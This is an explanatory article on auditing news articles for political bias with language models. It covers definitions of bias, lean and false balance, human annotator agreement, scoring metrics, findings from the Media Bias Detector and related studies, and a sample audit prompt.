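# Using a Language Model to Audit a News Article for Bias, and Testing Whether Its Critique Is Consistent

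## What news bias is and what a model's audit produces

News bias, or media bias, is one-sidedness in how journalists choose and present events. Scholars have studied it since at least the 1950s, for most of that time by having people read articles and code them by hand. An audit with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is faster. A reader, editor or researcher asks the model whether an article is slanted and gets an answer within seconds. The answer has its own selection and emphasis, so anyone who wants to rely on it needs to check whether it is also slanted and whether the model would give the same answer again.

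Researchers have not agreed on a definition of bias. Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023), in *The Media Bias Taxonomy*, screened 3,140 papers and found authors using different names for much the same thing. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, define bias as a tendency to report a story in a way that supports a pre-existing narrative. An older definition, which *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) traces to 1973, treats bias as imbalanced coverage, whether or not the coverage is accurate. Some authors also require bias to be deliberate, but Menzner and Leidner do not. An audit can hardly establish intent, since a text seldom reveals its writer's motives.

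### The forms bias takes

Loaded wording is the easiest form of bias to spot. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2024), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, call it lexical bias and note that a reader can identify it from the words of a single sentence. For example, a reporter uses loaded wording by writing that a man "is aggressive" instead of writing that he punched someone.

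Framing is choosing an angle that steers readers towards one reading of the facts. Reporters who focus on polls and momentum frame an election as a horse race and push the candidates' policies into the background.

A reporter's choice of which sources to quote can bias an article. According to ScienceBlog's account of a study by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, government officials overtook scientists in 1989 and 1990 as the people leading American newspapers cited most often on global warming.

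Omission means leaving out a fact that would change how readers understand the story. Menzner and Leidner (2024), in *Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization*, give the example of a story that mentions a protest but omits a larger counter-protest.

The choice of what to cover can bias the news before anyone writes an article. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) points to the ten front-page articles that the New York Times ran on Hillary Clinton's private email server in the eight days before the 2016 election, all of which might have been accurate.

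These forms of bias overlap. Haider and colleagues imagine a gloomy story about the economy that emphasizes high inflation and leaves out rising wages and high employment. That could be called either framing or selection of facts.

For an audit, it is more useful to distinguish kinds of bias by how much an auditor must know beyond the article. Loaded words are visible in the text, but noticing a missing fact takes outside knowledge. Fact-checking will not expose the omission, because every remaining claim may be true. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) concludes that detecting this kind of bias means comparing alternative selections of facts. *Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection* (2023) does this by listing the stakeholders who appear in other outlets' reports of the same event, then checking which of them the article leaves out.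 A model given only one article has to make that comparison from memory, which it cannot do for an event more recent than its training data. Bias in an outlet's choice of what to cover is even harder to detect, because no single article shows that choice.

Two experts marked up 300 articles from the New York Times, the Huffington Post and Fox News for a dataset called BASIL. Menzner and Leidner (2024) count 1,727 biased sentences in it. Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, attribute only 448 of them to word choice. The others sway the reader through the information they convey, which is often tangential or speculative, so an auditor who looked only for loaded words would miss most of what the experts marked.

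### Lean and bias

Suppose a newspaper reports that the state comptroller has found a hidden deficit in the governor's budget. Two readers from opposite parties will probably agree that the article leans against the governor's side, but they may disagree about whether it is biased. One may think any fair paper would have run the story the same way, while the other thinks this paper would have buried the same finding about a governor it liked.

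Lean is how far a text aligns with one political side, whether or not the facts warrant it. Haider and colleagues define it for American news as the extent to which an article aligns, openly or implicitly, with the viewpoints, policies or concerns of Republicans versus Democrats. An article can lean without naming a party. For example, the model they used tended to code support for social justice movements as Democratic-leaning even where the writer neither endorsed nor criticised anyone in politics. Bias is a departure from how the matter should have been covered, so measuring it requires a standard for correct coverage. Haider and colleagues conclude that such a standard is generally unavailable, and they therefore have the model rate lean and tone but refuse to give any article or publisher a bias score.

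Others do pick a reference point, but not the same one. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) reports that researchers commonly treat bias as deviation from neutrality. Menzner and Leidner (2026) describe it as deviation from some form of objective reality. The 1973 definition implies equal coverage. These standards agree on many stories, but they conflict when the evidence favours one party's account, because an article that follows the evidence is then no longer neutral. In the ratings by Haider and colleagues, the Wall Street Journal was the most neutral of ten outlets, probably because it carries so much business news. They warn readers not to conclude that it is unbiased.

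Outside statistics can sometimes supply the missing reference point. For instance, researchers have compared the amount of crime coverage with recorded crime rates and found the two unrelated or inversely related. Most political stories can't be checked against statistics that firm, so a model asked whether one is biased must rely on some standard of fair coverage, which it may not state.

### False balance

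The standards conflict most sharply when even treatment is itself the distortion. False balance means presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. The classic study, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), examined 636 articles on global warming from the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal between 1988 and 2002. SpaceDaily reported that 52.7% of these gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that its causes are exclusively natural. By following the professional norm of balanced reporting, the journalists helped to open a gap between what scientists had concluded and what the public read.

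An auditor who took neutrality as the standard would pass those articles and might well flag the ones that reported the science accurately. Haider and colleagues concede that their method cannot detect false equivalence within an article. Menzner and Leidner's 2024 instructions to a model include false balance among 27 bias types, but only where a clear consensus or evidence favours one side. The model then has the difficult task of determining where a consensus exists and how far it extends.

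In Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008), a blogger accepts that the Boykoffs found a real problem in how journalists described climate science, but faults them for conflating it with the separate question of what ought to be done. The Boykoffs had also counted 78% of articles as "balanced" between cautious and urgent, or voluntary and mandatory, courses of action. The objection has force because evidence can settle whether humans warm the planet, but not, by itself, how much a country should pay to stop it. A reporter who airs several views on that policy question may simply be doing the job. The BBC's guidance to its staff concerns the scientific question. According to iMediaEthics' *BBC Shares Climate Change Guidance*, the BBC instructs staff to avoid false balance and adds that reports need not include outright deniers of climate change.

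### Human judgement as a yardstick

Because there is no agreed reference point, researchers usually test a model against human judgements, called reference labels. These labels are less reliable than they sound.

BABE (Bias Annotations By Experts) is a standard dataset of 3,700 sentences from 14 American news outlets. Spinde and colleagues hired and trained master's students from the top fifth of their programmes. In the first three weeks each annotator submitted judgements alone, and the group then met weekly to discuss them. The researchers kept labels only from annotators who could give reasons for them, which excluded one person's work. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When judging whether a sentence was biased, eight annotators reached 0.39 over 1,700 sentences, and five of them reached 0.40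 over all 3,700.

Those are good figures for the field. Crowd workers, people paid to do small tasks online, had earlier labelled the same 1,700 sentences with an agreement of only 0.21. On two older datasets, agreement was about zero. The crowd workers also called 60% of the sentences biased, against 44% for the trained group. *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (2021), by the researcher behind both sets of labels, concludes that crowd workers struggle with the concept of media bias even when given detailed instructions.

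The researchers set each BABE label by majority vote, and later users see only that label. If five of eight annotators call a sentence "biased", the label doesn't record the three who disagreed, so a model that contradicts it may still agree with three trained readers. Voting evens out individual differences between annotators, but if most of them share a political outlook, the label still reflects it. Spinde and colleagues say they cannot guarantee a fully neutral expert.

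Agreement on political lean appears to be higher. Three doctoral students in communication rated 50 articles for Haider and colleagues on a scale from −5 to +5, and their scores correlated at 0.756 on average, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. This result is only loosely comparable with BABE's, because whole articles give raters more information than single sentences, and the researchers chose articles from across the whole range of lean, which tends to raise a correlation. Correlation also ignores constant differences between raters. If one rater placed every article two points further right than another did, their scores would still correlate perfectly.

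Readers' own politics are a more serious problem, because they affect how biased coverage seems. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper recruited 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 mixed or neutral. The students watched the same 36 minutes of American network news, made up of six segments on the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Lebanon. They then rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. The average rating was 6.7 among pro-Arab students and 2.9 among pro-Israeli students. Each group saw the coverage as biased against its own side, which psychologists now call the hostile media effect.

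Part of the gap in perceived bias came from different standards of fairness. A partisan who believes the truth lies almost wholly on one side will find an account in the middle unfair, even while agreeing with an opponent about what it contains. But the students also disagreed about the contents. The pro-Arab group recalled 42% of references to Israel as favourable and 26% as unfavourable, while the pro-Israeli group recalled 16% as favourable and 57% as unfavourable. The gap in perceived bias remained when the researchers controlled for perceived content, so both differences seem to have contributed. Opponents can agree on a text's lean and disagree only about whether it is biased, as Haider and colleagues expect, but strong partisans may disagree about the lean too.

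Knowing more about an issue, or not taking a side, does not clearly make someone a better judge of bias. Within both camps, students who rated themselves better informed saw more bias against their side. The neutral students averaged 3.8, close to the pro-Israeli group, but Vallone and colleagues did not treat that as the correct rating, because American opinion generally favoured Israel at the time and the better-informed neutral students fell midway between the camps. The effect does depend on people feeling strongly about the issue. Pilot studies with articles about the 1980 presidential race, run after the election when few participants still felt strongly, found no general tendency to see hostile bias.

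A 2018 British survey, which Menzner and Leidner cite in their 2026 paper, shows the same pattern outside the laboratory. Among left-wing respondents, 41% thought the BBC was biased to the right and 9% to the left. Among right-wing respondents, 50% thought it was biased to the left and 14% to the right. Partisans may well react to a model's verdicts the same way. If so, their complaints would be poor evidence that the model is unfair, and complaints from both sides would be equally poor evidence that it is fair.

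### What comes back, and how to score it

An audit usually returns a verdict, which is a label or score such as "leans left" or +2, and a critique, which explains the verdict in prose. The critique contains flags, which are single passages that the model marks as biased, each with a reason. Menzner and Leidner (2024) instructed the model to pick out biased sentences, assign each a bias type and a strength from 0 to 1, and add an overall assessment. Their examples gave a strength of 0.6 to a suggestive question about whether a local improvement plan also serves a politician's campaign, and 0.9 to one asking whether the plan is just a ploy to fool voters. Haider and colleagues have the model write its analysis before it gives the score. These parts can fail separately, so a sound verdict may rest on flags that no careful reader would accept.

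Researchers score a model's flags by comparing them with reference labels. For example, in a hypothetical article of 100 sentences, human raters might label 20 as biased, while the model flags 25.

| | Raters: biased | Raters: not biased |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the sentence | 15 | 10 |
| Model passes over it | 5 | 70 |

Accuracy is the share of all sentences on which the model and raters agree, here 85 out of 100. Precision is the share of the model's flags that the raters confirm, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of the raters' biased sentences that the model finds, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Editors can prioritize precision to avoid false alarms or recall to avoid missing biased sentences. F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, which gives 0.67 here and falls sharply if either is low.

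A useless model can have high accuracy. One that flagged nothing would agree with the raters on 80 of the 100 sentences, and in BASIL, where about 22% of sentences carry a bias label, it would agree with the labels on about 78%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. In the table, the model flags 25% of sentences and the raters flag 20%, so by chance they would agree on 5% as biased (0.25 × 0.20) and on 60% as unbiased (0.75 × 0.80), or 65% in all. They actually agree on 85%, which is 20 points above chance out of a possible 35, so kappa is 0.57. For the model that flags nothing, kappa is 0.

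People score no better than this on many of the same tasks. Haider's human raters agreed more on more concrete questions, with an average kappa of 0.73 on which party a sentence refers to, 0.52 on whether an article is report, analysis or opinion, and 0.49 on the tone of a sentence.

None of these measures shows which way the mistakes fall. Two models that each misjudge the lean of 40 articles out of 200 are both 80% accurate, even if one places 20 too far left and 20 too far right while the other places 38 too far left and 2 too far right. The first model's errors are random and largely cancel over many articles, but the second's are directional and add up. Anyone who ranked newspapers with the second model would place the press as a whole too far left. The scholar Groeling makes the same distinction in defining news bias, describing a biased portrayal of reality as one "systematically (not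 randomly) distorted". Counting the mistakes separately for each side reveals directional error, as does averaging the signed difference between the model's scores and the human ones. Both methods measure error relative to the human raters, so if the raters lean to one side, a model that matches them perfectly will show no directional error.

### Three meanings of "self-consistent"

Because human judgments of bias are such an uncertain standard, an appealing alternative is to test a model against itself. "Self-consistent" can then mean several things. In machine learning, self-consistency sampling means running a model several times on one question and taking the majority answer. This method produces a verdict, but other meanings of the term matter for checking one.

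Repeat stability is how often the same audit of the same article returns the same verdict. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs can give different verdicts. In a swap test, the auditor runs the article twice, altering only a name, a party or a source, to see whether the verdict changes. If a report on a senator's tax plan is judged fair when the senator is a Democrat and slanted when she is a Republican, the party label changed the verdict. A model that answered "leans left" to every article would pass both tests, so passing them doesn't show that its verdicts are accurate.

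The self-application test judges the model's critique by the standards it applies to the article. For example, vague attribution, which means crediting a claim to unnamed "experts" or "economists", is one of Menzner and Leidner's 27 bias types. A critique that flags a reporter for vague attribution and then appeals to what "many observers" believe fails the test, even if the model returns the same verdict on a hundred runs and with every name swapped.

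## Setting up an audit of one article

An audit starts with a written question, and its wording can change the verdict. The best-documented example of such an audit is the Media Bias Detector, which a lab at the University of Pennsylvania launched in June 2024 and Haider and colleagues described in *Science Advances* in September 2026. Five times a day, the system captures the homepages of large news publishers, ten at first and now 21. It ranks the articles by how prominently each page displays them and sends the top 20 to OpenAI's models for labelling. The 2024 dataset covers more than 140,000 articles. The results appear on a public dashboard, which Gupta, Haider and colleagues discussed with 13 experts in *Media Bias Detector* (2025). GPT-4o, which rates lean and tone, dates from 2024, so the results show what a careful set-up achieved with an old model.

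### Lean or bias

The Detector rates lean, which requires only the text and a rough idea of what each party stands for. It gives no "bias scores" because there is no agreed reference point and, Haider and colleagues argue, any single standard of truth they imposed would itself be biased. They also define bias as a systematic pattern across many articles, which one article cannot show. Instead of scoring bias, the Detector lets readers compare publishers' average leans on the same topic and decide for themselves which publisher is closer to the truth. Duncan Watts, who leads the lab, told Scheffler (2024), a science writer at the university, that the goal was "not to adjudicate what is true or even who is more biased".

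There is some evidence that people agree more about political slant than about other kinds of bias. For *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), Wessel, Spinde and colleagues asked 354 Americans to rate news articles for four kinds of bias. Agreement between people who rated the same article under the same definition, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.56 for political bias but only 0.18 for context bias (omitted facts, lopsided sourcing or gratuitous emotional detail), 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.11 for gender bias. The definitions of political bias all described one side getting better treatment than the other, which is close to lean.

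Rating political lean still takes judgement. In a sample output published by Haider and colleagues, GPT-4o gave −5, the strongest Democratic score, to a Guardian column about far-right riots in Britain, on the grounds that condemning racism and Islamophobia matches the Democrats' position. The score partly reflects how the model characterizes the two American parties, and a rater who saw them differently would score the column differently. The researchers accept that GPT-4o and their human raters could be biased in the same direction.

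A lean score does not establish whether an article is biased, so it makes sense to ask the model for the lean first and then ask separately whether the article breaks a standard stated in the prompt.

### Label, score or flags

A label such as "leans left" is easy to read and count, but it doesn't distinguish a slight lean from open campaigning. A score records both direction and degree. Haider and colleagues score lean in whole numbers from −5 (strongly Democratic) to +5 (strongly Republican), and tone on a second scale from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive).

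The lean and tone scales measure different things. A Breitbart article quoting a Trump spokeswoman's attack on Kamala Harris's ticket scored +5 for lean and −4 for tone, while an Associated Press analysis of Israeli strikes in Beirut and Tehran scored 0 and −4. With a single "bias" score, a reader might have mistaken grim news for slanted reporting.

The Detector also rates each headline separately from its article. On average, headlines leaned slightly more Republican than their articles, with the largest gap in business news. An auditor who asks for one score for the headline and text together would miss such a gap.

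Flags take longer to read than a score, but a reader can check each one against the article. In Menzner and Leidner's 2024 experiments, flags that matched the human labels were stronger on average than false alarms, but only by 0.115 on the BABE sentences and 0.072 on the BASIL articles, on a scale from 0 to 1. Discarding the weaker flags raised precision and lowered recall. Strength can help an editor decide which flags to read first, but the gap is too small to separate correct flags from false alarms. Using words such as "noticeable" and "significant" instead of decimals made no apparent difference.

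### Sentences or the whole article

Much of an article's lean comes from the way its parts fit together, such as which side speaks first and which gets the last word. Haider and colleagues do not rate the lean of single sentences because such ratings do not appear to be reliable. They ask simpler questions about each sentence:

- Is it a fact, an opinion, a quotation, something borderline or something else? "Fact" here means a claim that evidence could prove or disprove, whether or not it is true.
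- Is its tone positive, negative or neutral?
- Does it refer to Democrats, Republicans, both or neither?

Even the answer to the last question needs careful interpretation, because left-leaning publishers wrote more about Republicans than right-leaning publishers did. An auditor who took frequent mentions of a party as a sign of support would often get the direction of the bias wrong.

The model is given the whole article as a numbered list of sentences, so it can identify the exact sentence with a problem and judge it in context. Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing the Narrative*, instead split more than 30,000 articles about crime into 552,883 paragraphs and had models score each paragraph. That also locates a problem precisely, but a model given only one paragraph cannot check whether the next one gives the other side.

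To help analysts find omissions, the Detector compares outlets' reports of the same event in several steps:

1. It converts each of the day's articles into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It links any two articles whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Linked groups of three or more articles count as an event.
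3. GPT-4o adds articles that the grouping missed and removes ones that do not belong.
4. Within each event, the system takes the sentences labelled as facts and groups the similar ones, with a threshold of 0.8.
5. A smaller model summarizes each group in one sentence.

An analyst can then see which outlets left out a fact that others reported. On 1 October 2024, the day of the American vice-presidential debate, the system sorted 361 of 791 articles into 22 events. Three annotators sorted the headlines themselves and agreed with the system as closely as with one another (kappa of 0.92 in both cases). That check did not cover how the system groups facts. The method also cannot reveal a fact that every outlet left out.

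Someone auditing a single article can do something similar by hand. They can give the model two or three other outlets' reports of the same event and ask which facts appear in those reports but not in the audited article.

### Showing or hiding the outlet

The Detector's prompts do not name the publisher. A model that knows the outlet may judge its reputation instead of the text, so a blind audit is the safer default. But some questions require naming the outlet, such as whether a newspaper covers its own owner fairly.

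An auditor should remove the outlet's name from the body of the article as well as from the top of the page, because the model can use it as evidence. Another of the sample outputs from Haider and colleagues concerns a Fox News article in which the beach volleyball player Kerri Walsh Jennings talks about representing the United States at the Olympics. GPT-4o scored it +3, citing the article's patriotism and adding that the piece "features Fox News Digital, a media outlet known for its conservative leanings". The auditor should search the body for phrases such as "told Fox News Digital", photo credits, and links to the outlet's other stories.

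### Definitions and examples

"Bias" has many meanings, and models are very sensitive to which one a prompt gives them. Wessel and colleagues wrote three definitions for each of four kinds of bias, each in a short and a long version. For linguistic bias, one definition described loaded words, another grammar that hides who did something ("benefits were cut"), and the third demeaning labels for people. Each participant rated six articles on a scale from 1 to 6, using one definition for each kind of bias. Four models rated all 300 articles using each of the 24 versions.

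Participants' average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 under the loaded-words definition, 3.40 under the grammar definition and 2.97 under the demeaning-labels definition. In nearly every comparison, changing the definition shifted the models' ratings more than the participants', typically 1.3 to 4 times as much. For political bias, it moved the human average by at most 0.19 points and GPT-4o's by 0.76. The researchers suspect that people have a general idea of bias that softens the effect of any one definition, while models follow the wording more literally.

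Longer definitions, which added explanation and examples but kept the same concept, made little difference. For people, they shifted only the linguistic ratings, by about a quarter of a point. Borderline articles were generally the most sensitive to the choice of definition, and readers are also most likely to want a second opinion on them. Asking the models how confident they were did not help, because their stated confidence hardly changed even when their ratings did.

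The experiment did not test leaving out the definition. But if an auditor gives none, the model applies an unstated one, and the reader cannot tell which. Wessel and colleagues recommend using at least two definitions and reporting how much the results differ.

Readers need to see the exact wording of the prompt, as a paper by Kuo and colleagues illustrates. They describe searching for loaded language, selective framing, emotional appeals and omissions, but the prompt in their appendix covers only bias against racial and religious groups and tells the model to ignore bias unrelated to race. They report that the Daily Beast was the most likely of five outlets to publish biased paragraphs. Given that prompt, the finding concerns racial bias in crime reporting, and an article full of party propaganda could have scored zero.

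Examples can show the model what a point on the scale looks like. Menzner and Leidner supplied a moderate and a strong example for each type of bias. They avoided real political issues where they could, so that the examples would not bias the model on those issues. Haider and colleagues gave no examples in their lean prompt.

### Reasons before or after the score

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what it has already written. Its reasons can therefore influence the score only if it writes them first, since any written afterwards can only justify a number it has already given.

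Haider and colleagues have the model write its analysis before its ratings, which they say makes the ratings more consistent and gives human reviewers something to check. Kuo and colleagues use the opposite order. Their model answers yes or no, gives a score from 0 to 2, and then quotes and explains the biased sentences. Their best model, GPT-4o Mini, still matched the majority human score on 92.5% of paragraphs. That figure may overstate the model's accuracy, because the human raters also assessed its scores and could have been influenced by them.

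The two studies addressed different questions, so their results do not show which order is better. The order probably matters less with newer models that reason at length before they answer, but putting the analysis first still has no downside.

### How well the Detector matches people

To test the ratings of whole articles, Haider and colleagues divided the lean and tone scales into five bands each and picked two articles from each of the 25 combinations. The three doctoral students rated these 50 articles, and a separate group labelled the 1,011 sentences in 25 of them. The table compares the average agreement between two people with the average agreement between the model and a person.

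| Rating | Measure | Two people | Model and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article lean | Correlation | 0.756 | 0.800 |
| Article tone | Correlation | 0.772 | 0.786 |
| Report, analysis or opinion | Kappa | 0.518 | 0.577 |
| Sentence type | Kappa | 0.574 | 0.603 |
| Sentence tone | Kappa | 0.494 | 0.508 |
| Party a sentence refers to | Kappa | 0.731 | 0.685 |

The researchers call the two levels of agreement statistically indistinguishable, but with only 50 articles, they could have missed a real difference in either direction. The 95% confidence intervals for lean are wide, running from 0.602 to 0.875 between people and from 0.682 to 0.890 between the model and people.

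The result supports the conclusion that GPT-4o ranked these articles by lean much as three communication students did. The model's slightly higher figure for lean does not make it a better judge than the students, because a rater whose scores fall near the middle of a group will often correlate better with each member than the members do with one another.

The published test was stricter than the one Haider and colleagues released in 2025. In that earlier version, annotators saw the model's analysis and score and then accepted or corrected them. The researchers acknowledged then that independent ratings would be more rigorous.

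The Detector's average scores for publishers also correlate closely with two earlier rankings, one based on what audiences read and the other on crowd workers' labels (R² of 0.946 and 0.976, where 1 is a perfect fit). This is good evidence that the averages are reliable, but much weaker evidence for the score of any single article, because random errors cancel out only across many articles.

Haider and colleagues also ran the same prompts five times on 50 articles. The runs correlated at 0.99 on average for lean and 0.97 for tone. The lean score was identical in all five runs for 35 of the 50 articles, and the tone score for 37. Where the scores varied, they usually stayed within about a point of their average. So the lean score changed on 30% of articles despite the 0.99 correlation. These changes hardly affect a ranking of publishers, but an editor should not treat the difference between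 a +1 and a +2 as meaningful.

### Checklists and leading questions

Many researchers give the model a list of bias types and ask which ones it finds. Menzner and Leidner used 27 types, from ad hominem attacks to whataboutism. Shah, Shah and Attar (2025), in *Decoding News Bias*, used seven (political, gender, entity, racial, religious, regional and sensational) and asked the model only to mark each one 1 or 0. The Detector's prompts contain no list of faults.

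A checklist can help the model catch problems it might otherwise miss, and it gives each flag a reason a reader can dispute. Each flag also needs a quotation from the article, because the ones and zeros in Shah and colleagues' format give an editor nothing to check.

Models often name the wrong type of bias. In a sample of 133 biased sentences that Menzner and Leidner labelled by hand, GPT-4 named the right type 45% of the time. "Word choice" was the correct answer for 53 of those sentences, so always giving that answer would have been right about 40% of the time. The models also invented types that were not on the list, despite instructions to stick to it.

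A longer list of bias types does not always work better. Replacing the 27 types with a coarser set lowered GPT-3.5's F1 from 0.58 to 0.53 on BABE but raised it from 0.33 to 0.35 on BASIL.

Each type of bias on the list also adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose a model checks a fair article against each type and has a 3% chance of wrongly finding it, independently of the others. With seven types, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.97⁷, or 19%. With 27 types, it is 56%. Real errors are not independent, but the risk still grows with the length of the list.

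The question "What biases does this article contain?" assumes that there are some. Models are trained to do what users ask, so they are likely to list a few biases even when the article is fair, and that critique can sound as plausible as a critique of a slanted article.

The results from Shah and colleagues fit this explanation. They prompted GPT-4o mini to look for language that might indicate bias, and it found at least one type of bias in about half of 9,790 articles. When the researchers reviewed a selection, they found that some of the articles it had marked as biased were neutral reports. The model marked a report of people drowning in a river during a Hindu observance as religious bias, and one about a college sports conference that might lose a member as regional bias. The researchers attribute these mistakes to sensitivity to keywords, which could cause the same mistakes even if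 the prompt were neutral.

The Detector's lean prompt is also somewhat leading. Haider and colleagues ask the model to summarize "in what ways" the article supports the Democrats or the Republicans, and only afterwards mention that 0 means no clear lean. That wording may have caused the volleyball article's +3. But GPT-4o gave 0 to an article about a Turkish Olympic shooter and to another about Vince Vaughn's star on the Hollywood Walk of Fame, so the wording doesn't always produce a lean score.

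Neither group compared its prompt with a neutral version on the same articles, so the size of the effect is unknown. An auditor can easily take the precaution of asking whether there is a problem before asking what it is, and making "none" an ordinary answer.

### A prompt to start from

The following prompt combines these choices. Nobody has tested its exact wording against human raters, so an auditor should try it on a few articles whose slant is already clear.

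> The numbered sentences below are a news article from [date]. I removed the names of the outlet and the author. If you recognise either, do not let that affect your answer.
>
> 1. Say whether this is a news report, an analysis or an opinion piece.
> 2. Describe anything in the text that favours Democrats and anything that favours Republicans. There may be nothing on either side.
> 3. Score the article's lean from −5 (strongly favours Democrats) to +5 (strongly favours Republicans). Use 0 for no clear lean. A lean is not in itself a fault.
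> 4. If this is a report or an analysis, say whether it meets this standard: the writer should avoid words that add only praise or blame, say who makes each disputed claim, and give competing claims the weight that the evidence supports. Many articles meet it.
> 5. If it falls short, copy each sentence at fault in full, with its number. Name the part of the standard it breaks and suggest a rewording that keeps every fact.
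> 6. Do not fault the writer for a quoted speaker's opinions. Consider only how the writer uses the quotation.
> 7. List separately any important facts that you think are missing, and say where I could check them. Do not count these as faults.

Each part has a purpose:

- **Opening:** Removing the names makes the audit blind. The date warns the model that the event may be more recent than its training data, and the numbers make flags easy to find.
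- **Step 1:** Readers expect an opinion piece to take a side, so the same lean means something different there than in a news report.
- **Step 2:** The analysis comes before the score and can influence it. Asking about both parties, and allowing for neither, makes the question less leading.
- **Step 3:** A signed score records direction and degree, and the last sentence keeps lean separate from bias.
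- **Step 4:** The model has to apply a standard that the reader can see and reject. The clause about evidence guards against false balance, and the last two sentences make a clean result acceptable.
- **Step 5:** The quotation lets a reader check the flag. The rewording tests it, because a sentence that cannot be improved without losing a fact may not have been biased.
- **Step 6:** A reporter who accurately quotes an inflammatory speech has not necessarily written an inflammatory article.
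- **Step 7:** The model may be relying on an outdated or false memory, so a suspected omission is only a lead until someone checks it.

For news from another country, the auditor should replace the two parties. Running the audit again with a different standard in step 4, such as equal space for each side's sources, will show how much the critique depends on the standard.

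## What models catch and what they miss

In the Media Bias Detector, GPT-4o agreed with trained students about as well as the students agreed with one another. In other tests, language models have ranged from no better than guessing to almost as good as the best purpose-built software. Some of that range comes from differences between the models, and the rest comes from the question asked, the length of the text and where the reference labels came from.

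### Left, centre or right

In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 12,000 news articles, with equal numbers labelled left, centre and right. The articles and labels came from AllSides, a website that rates the political lean of news outlets. Each model received the headline, the text and the same few examples, and had to answer with one of the three labels.

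The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the AllSides label on 48% of the articles, and GPT-5 matched it on 47.5%. Because the three labels are equally common, guessing would match a third of the time, whatever mix of answers a model gives. Sonnet's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.480 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333), or 0.22. Ministral 3 14B had a kappa of 0.003, which is practically no better than guessing.

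All the commercial models called too many articles "centre", a habit known as centre collapse. Three of the four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did the same to a lesser extent. The habit affects how much each verdict is worth, as these invented figures for 300 articles show:

| | Model says left | Model says centre | Model says right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 left articles | 35 | 60 | 5 |
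| 100 centre articles | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| 100 right articles | 5 | 60 | 35 |

This model is right half the time overall, but only 40% of its "centre" verdicts are correct (80 of 200), compared with 70% of its "left" verdicts (35 of 50). A "centre" verdict from such a model should therefore give an editor little reassurance. A balanced test set is useful because the same model would appear very accurate on a newspaper that ran mostly centrist articles.

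### Slant in the models' own writing

A model has to write its critique, so it matters whether the pull towards the centre also affects its writing. In a second stage, Kennedy and colleagues had each model summarize 1,000 other articles in about 100 tokens (word fragments) each. The model wrote four summaries of each article: one faithful to the original, one centrist, one left-wing and one right-wing. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary.

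| Model | Articles labelled correctly | Left-wing summaries judged left | Right-wing summaries judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.0% | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.0% | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| Grok 4 | 42.9% | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 24.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 39.6% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.3% | 51.9% | 32.4% |
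| Phi 4 mini | 35.4% | 17.4% | 9.9% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 33.5% | 72.4% | 17.0% |

Most summaries that missed their intended slant came out as "centre", and few had the opposite slant. Writing slant and recognizing it seem to be different skills. Grok 4 wrote the most recognizable partisan summaries but ranked fourth at labelling articles, while Ministral wrote passable left-wing summaries but could not label articles at all.

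Gemini 3 Pro, the judge, overused "centre" in the first stage too, so some of the summaries it called centrist may have been slanted. But it recognized nearly all of Grok's left-wing summaries and most of its right-wing ones, so the large differences between models must come at least partly from their writing. Gemini gave the faithful summaries the original article's label only 38% to 44% of the time, but it matched that label only 47% of the time when judging the articles themselves, so the summaries may have lost very little slant.

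Kennedy and colleagues attribute centre collapse to safety training that favours cautious language. Their main evidence is that Grok, whose developer tries to avoid needless refusals, wrote the most partisan summaries. This makes the explanation plausible but unproven, since they did not compare versions of a model with and without such training.

### What the AllSides labels measure

A model can also be marked wrong because the reference label is wrong for the article. According to *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), in-house experts at AllSides label both outlets and individual articles over several rounds of review. Yet *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020) reports that only 1,080 articles, or 3.11%, in the collection Kennedy and colleagues used have a different label from their outlet.

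That is surprisingly few. In the BASIL dataset, where a human annotator judged the lean of each article, *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) notes that all three outlets published many centrist ones. AllSides may pick articles that are typical of their outlets, or, as *Do You Think It's Biased?* (2021) suggests, its labels may largely restate the outlet's rating.

*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the labels are linked to the outlet. On the same collection, GPT-4o matched 62% of the labels from the text alone and 68% when the prompt listed which outlets usually lean left, centre or right, even though the researchers did not tell it where each article came from. An older system improved from 51% to 72% when its developers added the Twitter biographies of the outlets' followers, which contain no information about any particular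 article.

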